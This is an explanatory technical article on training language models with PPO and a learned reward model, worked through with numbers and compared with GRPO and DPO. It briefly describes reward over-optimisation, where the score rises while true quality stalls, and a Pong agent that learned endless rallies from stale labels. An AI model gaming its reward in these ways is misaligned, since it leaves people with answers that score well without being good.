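# Proximal Policy Optimisation with a Learned Reward Model for Aligning Language Models: Benefits and Costs at Scale

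## What the method is, and the three choices inside it

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with a learned reward model is a method for training a language model on its own answers. The language model answers a prompt, a second model called the reward model scores the answer, and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model is trained on judgements in which people, or another AI system, picked the better of two answers. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks where nobody can write a rule for what makes an answer good.

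In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the policy, and an answer it samples for training is a rollout. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, used to measure how far training has moved the policy.

### The pipeline on one request for medical advice

Suppose a user writes, "I have had a headache for three days and ibuprofen isn't helping. Can I take more?" After pre-training alone, a language model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It may well continue with a second complaint about headaches, because that is what tends to come next on a web forum.

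The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A person writes a good answer to a request, and training raises the probability that the model gives to that answer, token by token. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used about 13,000 prompts and about 40 contractors at this stage. The resulting model answers questions in roughly the right manner. But good demonstrations are slow and expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely come down to one correct text, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Most people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one.

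The next stage collects preferences. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the headache question. Suppose answer A tells the user to double the dose, answer B gives the daily limit on the packet and lists the warning signs that call for a doctor the same day, and answer C declines to discuss medicines. A labeller ranks them B, C, A, which yields three pairs (B over C, B over A and C over A). Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time, on about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. The labellers also flagged faults such as harmful advice. They agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a fair share of the next model's training data reflects disagreement between labellers.

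That next model is the reward model. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training fits it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores, which makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

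Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. The score of an answer is $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. The loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

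If answer B scores 1.5 and answer A scores 0.5, the difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeller prefers B, and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the scores were reversed, it would add 1.31. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) also explains the formula as a model of how raters behave. In this model, a rater perceives each answer's true worth plus a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the rater's choice probabilities are exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss, so a raw score has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

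Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, receives prompts, writes answers and collects scores. What it maximises is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{P}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

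Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the collection of prompts, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

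The penalty is there because the reward model has only ever seen certain kinds of answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it: it holds the policy in the region where the scores are accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply. They also restate a known result, that the objective has an exact solution:

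$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy is the reference model with its odds reweighted by reward. If B scores one point more than A, then at $\beta = 1$ the odds of B against A rise by a factor of 2.7. At $\beta = 0.1$ they rise by a factor of about 22,000, and A all but vanishes. That is why a small change in $\beta$ can matter more than a good deal of labelling.

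Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible because it sums over every possible answer, and picking discrete tokens is not differentiable. The method therefore uses reinforcement learning, which needs only samples and their scores. PPO estimates the advantage of each token, meaning how much better it turned out than expected, using a critic, another model that predicts the coming reward from a partial answer. It then clips each update so that no single batch moves the policy far. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. During this stage the policy will write answers to the headache question that no labeller saw, perhaps one with a longer list of warning signs, and the reward model has to score them without human help. Most of what the method can gain, and much of what can go wrong with it, comes from scoring new answers this way.

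### Where the method came from

The learned reward is slightly older than PPO. In June 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robot tasks without giving them the game score or the robot's true reward. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices, and the agent trained against that model. People labelled less than 1% of the agent's interactions. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. The paper used two other policy-gradient methods, A2C and TRPO, instead of PPO.

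Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced PPO a month later in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), to reuse each batch of experience for several updates without destabilising the policy. They tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82, while the same objective with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. The policies were networks with two layers of 64 units, and the rewards came from the simulator. The results are good evidence that the update rule is stable, but they don't test learned rewards or models with billions of parameters.

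InstructGPT combined the method's components and applied them to GPT-3. In Ouyang and colleagues' evaluation, labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully built prompt. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

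The 1.3-billion result reflects the entire pipeline, including the demonstrations, though people often cite it as a triumph for PPO. The 73.4% win rate against a 175-billion-parameter model that had stopped after supervised fine-tuning is more telling, because it reflects only the combined effect of the preference data and the reinforcement learning. The other baselines were GPT-3, with and without the prompt, and models fine-tuned on public task collections. None of them learned from the same comparisons by a different method, so the paper could not show whether the gain required PPO or just the comparisons.

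### Three choices that come apart

Later work made other routes available, and they show that the method bundles three decisions.

One choice is whether to train online or offline. Online training keeps sampling new answers from the policy as it changes, while offline training uses a fixed dataset. "Online" can be ambiguous, because answers and judgements can be fresh or stale independently of each other. InstructGPT's policy trained on fresh answers, but most of the comparisons behind its reward model came from the earlier, supervised models. Christiano and colleagues tested an agent that kept playing while all its labels came from the start of training. They used a program that knew the true reward in place of human raters. The agent did badly, and in Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies.

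Another choice is where the reward comes from. It can come from a learned model, as above, or from a check such as a unit test or a known answer, which makes it a verifiable reward. There can also be no separate reward. No complete check exists for the headache question, because a program could confirm that the stated dose is under the limit but not that the answer was wise or kind. For a sum with a known result, a learned model of human taste is hard to justify.

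Another choice is whether to use a critic. The algorithm needs a baseline to determine whether a score of 2 is good for a given prompt, and a critic can supply one for every token. Averaging the scores of several answers to the same prompt gives a cruder baseline, but requires little beyond generating those answers.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) takes the second way. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it with the complaint that the critic is typically about as large as the policy, and hard to train when the reward arrives only at the last token. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, scores them $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and gives every token of answer $i$ the same advantage:

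$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Four answers to the headache question with scores of 3, 3, 1 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the first two get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. The drawback is that the group estimate is noisy. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts its error on the order of $1/\sqrt{G}$ for $G$ answers, so halving the error takes four times as many answers. DeepSeek sampled 64 per question. GRPO raised the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The comparison is with the same model before reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether a critic would have done better or worse.

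GRPO originally used a learned reward model, though many readers associate it with verifiable rewards. Later work on reasoning often replaces the reward model with a check. For instance, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives an answer 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise, and leaves the advantage formula unchanged. With such a reward, the policy learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, since every score equals the mean. The choice of reward is therefore separate from the choice of critic, although the two often change together in practice.

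Direct preference optimisation (DPO) goes further and drops the reward model, the critic and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution given above and turn it around, so that the reward is a function of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The intractable $Z(x)$ is still there. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Write $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$ for the implied score of an answer, and the loss has the same shape as the reward model's:

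$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Training raises the probability of answer B and lowers that of answer A, each measured against the reference model, and makes the largest updates for pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. In theory, DPO and PPO have the same optimum, but with finite data they may not reach it, because the fixed pairs directly constrain the policy only on the answers they contain. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling sentiment and matched or beat it at summarising and single-turn dialogue. Such a comparison changes all three decisions at once, so it can't show which of them caused a difference in results.

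Online DPO helps to separate them. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sample two answers from the current policy at every step, ask a large language model which is better, and apply the ordinary DPO loss to the pair. This makes the data online without adding a reward model or a critic. Comparing it with offline DPO does not perfectly isolate the effect of fresh data, because the labeller also changed, from people for the offline pairs to a model for the online ones.

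| Method | Data | Reward | Baseline | Large models in use during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Online | Learned (a verifiable reward also works) | Critic | Policy, reference, reward model, critic |
| GRPO | Online | Learned or verifiable | Group average | Policy, reference, and a reward model if the reward is learned |
| DPO | Offline | None separate | None | Policy, reference |
| Online DPO | Online | None separate; a language model picks the better answer | None | Policy, reference, judging model |

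The rows describe usual practice rather than fixed rules. Guo and colleagues list variants of DPO that use a reward model to label new answers from the policy. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the statisticians' survey of the same title), Lambert notes that one could combine PPO's clipping with a baseline averaged from the other answers to the same prompt. Lambert adds that many recent set-ups for reasoning omit the KL penalty, so they can also omit the reference model.

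A team deciding whether to run PPO with a learned reward model is making three separate choices. Online data requires generating text throughout training. A learned reward requires buying labels and then watching for over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. A critic requires keeping another large model in memory and training it. The team has to judge which of these is worth the added work and compute, and on what kinds of task.

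## One training update, worked through with numbers

A PPO run repeats one cycle many times. The policy writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, the critic makes its predictions, and the optimiser takes a few gradient steps on both policy and critic before discarding the batch. Ouyang and colleagues ran about 500 cycles of 512 answers each. The reward model scores each answer as a whole, but nearly everything else happens token by token. PPO treats each token as a separate decision based on the prompt and the tokens so far.

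To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the policy answers the headache question with "Ask your doctor", and each word is one token. Most of the settings come from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of an OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts. The exception is the penalty coefficient $\beta$, which is 0.1 here, rather than that study's 0.05 or the 0.02 used by Ouyang and colleagues, to make the penalty easier to see.

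### Spreading one score over the tokens

As the policy samples, the software stores the log-probability of each token. Call the policy at this moment $\pi_{\text{old}}$, since it will soon be out of date. The reference model then processes the same text, which gives the log-probability that it would have assigned to each token. The difference between the two is the token's log-ratio. *Safe RLHF* (2023) writes out the usual rule for turning log-ratios and a score into token rewards. In this section's notation, for an answer of $T$ tokens, it is:

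$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})} & t < T \\[2ex] r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_T\mid x, y_{<T})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_T\mid x, y_{<T})} & t = T \end{cases}$$

Every token pays its own KL penalty, and the last token also collects the reward model's score. Let that score be 1.5.

| Token | Log-ratio to the reference | Penalty | Score | Token reward |
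|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.2 | 0.02 | – | −0.02 |
| your | −0.1 | −0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| doctor | 0.3 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 1.47 |

"Ask" is 1.22 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model ($e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$), so the penalty reduces its reward by 0.02. "Your" is slightly less likely under the policy than under the reference model, so the penalty term increases its reward by 0.01. One token's log-ratio can be negative, even though a KL divergence never is, because it is only a single-sample estimate of the divergence. The log-ratios over the whole answer add up to 0.4, so the penalty reduces the score by 0.04, to 1.46.

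The reward model's training loss applies only at the final, end-of-answer token, so its outputs before that token mean very little and can't be used as scores for each word. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* lists the outputs for one summary, which start at −4.87 on the first token and reach 0.65 on the last. Only the 0.65 counts as the summary's score, so training needs another way to work out which tokens deserve credit for it.

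### Advantages from the critic's predictions

That job falls to the critic, which predicts how much token reward is still to come. Suppose it predicts 0.8 from the prompt alone, 0.9 once the answer reads "Ask", and 1.1 once it reads "Ask your". After the last token nothing is left to collect, so the value there is zero. Write $V(s_t)$ for the prediction made just before token $t$. Each token then produces a prediction error:

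$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The discount $\gamma$ would make later rewards count for less. For language models it is normally 1, because, as Lambert explains, the thing being optimised is the whole answer. The errors in the example are:

- Ask: −0.02 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.08
- your: 0.01 + 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.21
- doctor: 1.47 + 0 − 1.1 = 0.37

Each number is the change in outlook when the token arrived. One could use these errors directly as advantages, but "Ask" would then get credit only for the critic's opinion of what follows it and none for the score that actually came. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots, adds the later errors with shrinking weights:

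$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l} = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \hat{A}_{t+1}$$

The second form is the one that programs use, working backwards from the end of the answer. With $\lambda = 0.95$:

- doctor: 0.37
- your: 0.21 + 0.95 × 0.37 ≈ 0.56
- Ask: 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.56 ≈ 0.61

All three advantages are positive because the answer did better than the critic predicted at every token. GRPO would have given all three tokens the same advantage.

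The formula is also a weighted average of several estimates. For "Ask", the first estimate uses the critic's prediction after one token (0.08), and the second uses its prediction after two (0.08 + 0.21 = 0.29). The third subtracts the critic's starting prediction from the rewards that actually arrived (1.46 − 0.8 = 0.66). GAE weights these by 0.05, 0.0475 and 0.9025, which again gives 0.61. The real outcome dominates in this three-token answer but has less influence on the early tokens of a long one. The summaries in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* run to at most 53 tokens, and at $\lambda = 0.95$ the last token's error reaches the first token of a 53-token summary with a weight of about 7%. For a thousand-token answer the weight is practically zero, and the early tokens are trained almost entirely on the critic's forecasts, which is why some recent methods raise $\lambda$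 with the length of the answer.

Many implementations then rescale the advantages across the batch to have mean zero and standard deviation one. This turns a positive advantage negative if it was below the batch mean. The example leaves this step out.

### What a wrong prediction does

Suppose the correct value after "Ask" is 0.9 but the critic outputs 1.4. The prediction error for "your" becomes 0.01 + 1.1 − 1.4 = −0.29, and its advantage falls from 0.56 to 0.06, so the policy learns very little from a good token. The table gives the advantages with the correct and the wrong prediction at three settings of $\lambda$. "Doctor" is omitted because its advantage is 0.37 in every case.

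| $\lambda$ | Ask, value correct | Ask, value wrong | your, value correct | your, value wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.08 |

The damage to "your" is the same half point at every setting, so raising $\lambda$ to 1 does not repair it. It looks like the worse of the two problems, but it is the more harmless one. The prediction after "Ask" serves as the baseline for whatever token comes next, and an error in it shifts the advantage of every candidate ("your", "a", "the") by the same amount. Shifting them all equally leaves the average gradient unchanged:

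$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = 0$$

for any baseline $b(s)$ that does not depend on the token chosen. A bad baseline adds noise, and more samples average the noise away.

The advantage of "Ask" uses the same prediction as a forecast of what "Ask" leads to, so an overestimate gives the token too much credit. The error doesn't cancel, because another opening word would lead to a different partial answer with a different error. At $\lambda = 0$, the whole half-point error enters the advantage of "Ask". At $\lambda = 0.95$, only a twentieth of it does, and at $\lambda = 1$, none does. This matches what Schulman and colleagues prove for GAE in general. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic adds no bias however poor it is, and with a smaller $\lambda$, it adds bias only to the extent that its predictions are wrong.

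The drawback of setting $\lambda = 1$ is variance. Suppose the policy had written "Ask your dentist", with the same log-ratios, and the reward model had given it 0.5. "Ask" is no worse a first word than before, but at $\lambda = 1$ its advantage drops from 0.66 to −0.34, because it includes the full effect of a word sampled two steps later. At $\lambda = 0.95$ it drops from 0.61 to −0.29, which is not much better. At $\lambda = 0$ it stays at 0.08. In an answer of several hundred tokens, a high $\lambda$ adds the randomness of all the later choices to the advantages of the early tokens in the same way.

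Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, put the trade in one line. If $\hat g_B$ is the gradient estimated from $B$ answers and $g$ the true one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_B - g\|^2 = \|b\|^2 + \frac{\mathcal{V}}{B}$$

where $b$ is the bias and $\mathcal{V}$ the variance contributed by a single answer. A larger batch shrinks the variance term and does nothing to the bias. A team that can afford enormous batches therefore has less use for a low $\lambda$, and less use for a critic. A team whose rollouts are long and expensive is in the opposite position, provided that its critic is any good.

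### The clipped policy step

The policy can now move. The plain approach would be to raise the log-probability of each token in proportion to its advantage, once, and then sample a fresh batch. Sampling is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps per batch. After the first of them, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one,

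$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

and maximises the clipped objective:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The function $\mathrm{clip}$ replaces any ratio outside the interval $[1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon]$ with the nearer endpoint. With the usual $\epsilon = 0.2$, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

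The token "your" has an advantage of 0.56. If its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.27 after two steps, the ratio is 1.35. The unclipped term is 1.35 × 0.56 = 0.76 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.56 = 0.67. The objective uses the smaller term, 0.67, which no longer depends on the policy's parameters, so its gradient is zero and the token has no further influence on this batch's updates.

In the "dentist" version of the answer, the token "your" has an advantage of −0.39, so training should make it less likely. The cut-off is now at the lower end, so the gradient vanishes once the ratio falls below 0.8. If the ratio has instead risen to 1.35 because steps on other tokens pushed it up, the gradient stays on and pushes it back down.

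| Advantage of "your" | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.39 | Raises the probability |
| 0.56 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | Raises the probability |
| 0.56 | 1.35 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 | None |
| −0.39 | 0.70 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.31 | None |
| −0.39 | 1.10 | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.43 | Lowers the probability |
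| −0.39 | 1.35 | −0.52 | −0.47 | −0.52 | Lowers the probability |

The minimum makes the rule one-sided. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues call the result a pessimistic bound, because clipping removes the gain from moving too far in the wanted direction but keeps the loss from moving in the wrong one. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the rule as an on-off switch. A token keeps its gradient if $\hat{A}_t(\rho_t - 1) \le 0$ or $|\rho_t - 1| \le \epsilon$, and loses it otherwise.

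On the first gradient step of a batch, every ratio is 1 if the sampling and training software agree on the probabilities, so a run that takes only one step per batch never clips anything. Clipping can take effect when a run takes several steps per batch. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 into eight parts and took one step on each, while *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* lists four passes over the whole batch.

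Clipping also doesn't guarantee that the ratio stays below 1.2. One large step can carry it well past the limit, and so can steps on other tokens, because all tokens share the same parameters. The clipped token's gradient is then zero, so clipping does not bring the ratio back. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces this abrupt cutoff with a weight that shrinks smoothly as the probability moves away from its old value and turns negative beyond the limit, which reverses the gradient.

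A more basic complaint is that PPO uses the ratio for a single sampled token to limit how far the policy moves. Averaged over all the tokens the old policy might have sampled, the ratio's distance from 1 does measure that movement. Half this average, $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}|\rho_t - 1|$, is the total variation distance, the share of probability that has shifted between tokens. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single token's ratio can be badly misleading with a vocabulary as large as a language model's. A rare token that goes from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far beyond the limit, though it has gained less than one percentage point. A common token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 loses 19 points, but its ratio of 0.81 is just inside the limit. In the paper's training runs, the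 clipped tokens mostly had probabilities below 0.15, and lifting the limit for tokens below 0.1 made learning markedly faster.

The same paper has the best evidence here that some limit is necessary for language models. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems, all of which it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods with no limit on the update eventually collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent this. It was enough to block updates that came from a negative advantage and had cut a token's probability by 0.5 or more, which were never more than about 0.5% of the total. Raising that threshold to 0.8 did not prevent the collapse. They tentatively suggest that punishing a token the model considers very likely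 may damage what it learned before.

These runs used verifiable rewards and no critic. They support limiting the size of updates in online training, which both PPO and GRPO do, but they don't test whether to learn the reward or keep a critic. Qi and colleagues propose limiting the shift in probability instead of the ratio. In a further test with a learned reward model, their method raised the reward model's score faster and further than GRPO did. This is weak evidence of better answers, because training optimised that same score.

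### Updating the critic

On the same batch, the critic learns to predict what actually happened. The usual target for each position is the old prediction plus the advantage, $\hat{V}_t = V_{\text{old}}(s_t) + \hat{A}_t$, which the software computes once and then holds fixed. The loss is the squared error:

$$L^{V}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_\psi(s_t) - \hat{V}_t)^2\big]$$

where $\psi$ stands for the critic's parameters. For "Ask your doctor" the targets are 1.41, 1.46 and 1.47, against predictions of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1, and the average squared error is 0.28. Some implementations use the plain sum of the remaining token rewards as the target (1.46, 1.48 and 1.47 here), which amounts to setting $\lambda = 1$ for the critic while the policy keeps a lower value. That stops the critic from learning from its own mistakes, at the price of noisier targets.

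One rollout is weak evidence of whether a prediction was right. If the critic had predicted the mistaken value of 1.4 after "Ask", its prediction would look nearly perfect against this answer's total of 1.48. The error would show only in the average over many answers beginning with "Ask".

The critic's loss often has a clip of its own. In the pseudocode of *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), the loss at each position is the larger of two squared errors, one for the new prediction and one for the new prediction held within $\eta$ of the old one:

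$$\max\Big\{\big(V_\psi(s_t)-\hat{V}_t\big)^2,\; \big(\mathrm{clip}(V_\psi(s_t),\,V_{\text{old}}(s_t)-\eta,\,V_{\text{old}}(s_t)+\eta)-\hat{V}_t\big)^2\Big\}$$

Suppose $\eta = 0.2$, the critic's prediction from the prompt alone has risen from 0.8 to 1.1, and the target is 1.41. The plain squared error is 0.10. The clipped prediction is 1.0, with a squared error of 0.17. The loss uses the larger error, which does not depend on the current prediction, so the critic's prediction at that position stops moving until the next batch.

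Both Ouyang and colleagues and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* initialise the critic as a copy of the reward model. The copy already separates good finished answers from bad ones, but its outputs on unfinished answers are the mostly negative numbers described above. It has to learn to forecast from unfinished answers during the early batches before the advantages are very reliable.

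### Clipping and the KL penalty do different jobs

The update restrains the policy in two ways, both based on a ratio of probabilities. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, so the baseline changes with every batch. The KL penalty compares it with the reference model, which usually stays the same for the whole run. "Doctor" was 1.35 times as likely under the sampling policy as under the reference model, so the KL penalty reduced its reward by 0.03 but left its gradient intact. "Your" became 1.35 times as likely as it had been when the batch began, so clipping set its gradient to zero.

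| | Clipping | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the policy with | The policy that wrote the batch | The reference model |
| Point of comparison moves | Every batch | Usually never |
| Acts through | The gradient of a token | The reward of a token |
| Effect of going further | No more gain from this batch | A rising cost |
| Limits | One update | Total movement over the run |

Clipping and the KL penalty cannot replace each other, because clipping limits the change in each update while the penalty discourages total drift from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives "doctor" a probability of 0.10 at some point, and ten updates in a row each multiply it by 1.2. Clipping allows every one of these updates, and the probability rises to 0.62. The log-ratio to the reference model is now 1.82, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts 0.18 from the reward each time the policy uses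 the token. If "doctor" scores a full point more than "dentist", the policy will keep using it despite the penalty.

The KL penalty cannot prevent a single overly large update. In PPO, the penalty is part of the token rewards, which the software computes from the stored probabilities before the first gradient step, so it stays the same however far the policy moves while training on that batch. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, where it changes at every step, but it still pulls the policy towards the reference model rather than towards the policy that generated the batch. In the first batch of a PPO run, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and the token rewards contain no penalty.

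A footnote in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) confuses the old policy with the reference model, putting the reference model in the denominator of the clipped ratio. Taken literally, that formula would have clipped "doctor" before the first step, and no token's own gradient could have raised its probability more than 20% above the reference model's during the entire run. *Back to Basics* (2024) gives the formula with $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and adds that this is not the reference model.

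Some of the confusion goes back to the original PPO paper, in which Schulman and colleagues tested both clipping and a KL penalty as ways to limit a single update. The penalty measured distance from the old policy. Their adaptive version doubled the coefficient when an update moved the policy more than 1.5 times the target distance, and halved it when the movement was less than the target divided by 1.5. On their robotics tasks, the KL versions averaged between 0.62 and 0.74, compared with 0.82 for the best clipping setting. Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used a penalty with the same name, also with an optional adaptive coefficient, but measured distance from the original language model. RLHF kept this later penalty, though many PPO programs still monitor KL to the old policy and abandon the remaining steps on a batch once it passes a threshold,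 as Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) describe in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*.

The two settings also need separate tuning. The clipping limit of 0.2 used for simulated robots has needed little change for language models, but the right $\beta$ depends on how far one can trust the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings were poor both with no KL penalty and with a coefficient of 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, cutting $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.0325 improved runs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model but not runs with smaller reward models.

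## Building the reward model

A reward model's reliability depends mostly on choices the team makes before PPO training begins: who judges the answers, which answers they compare, and what the reward model outputs.

### Who judges, and which answers they compare

A hired labeller may follow written guidelines and still not know whether a stated dose of ibuprofen is safe. A doctor would know, but doctors' time is expensive. To save time, experts can instead write marking criteria that an AI model applies to thousands of answers. PRBench, a collection of legal and financial tasks, includes such criteria.

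Users are the cheapest source of human judgements. LitBench, a dataset of short stories from Reddit, pairs stories written for the same prompt and counts the one with more votes as better, after some filtering for vote margin and posting time. Nobody compared the two stories directly, so the label partly reflects luck. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 such pairs, and it picked the story with more votes in 79% of pairs it had not seen.

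AI models can label far more answers than people can. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) produced about 164,000 training examples by having gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, score answers. A reward model trained on such scores learns the scoring model's preferences, including its mistakes. Even the strongest models do not always give the same labels. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mark the same medical answers on 454 yes-or-no criteria, and all three agreed on 81.5% of them.

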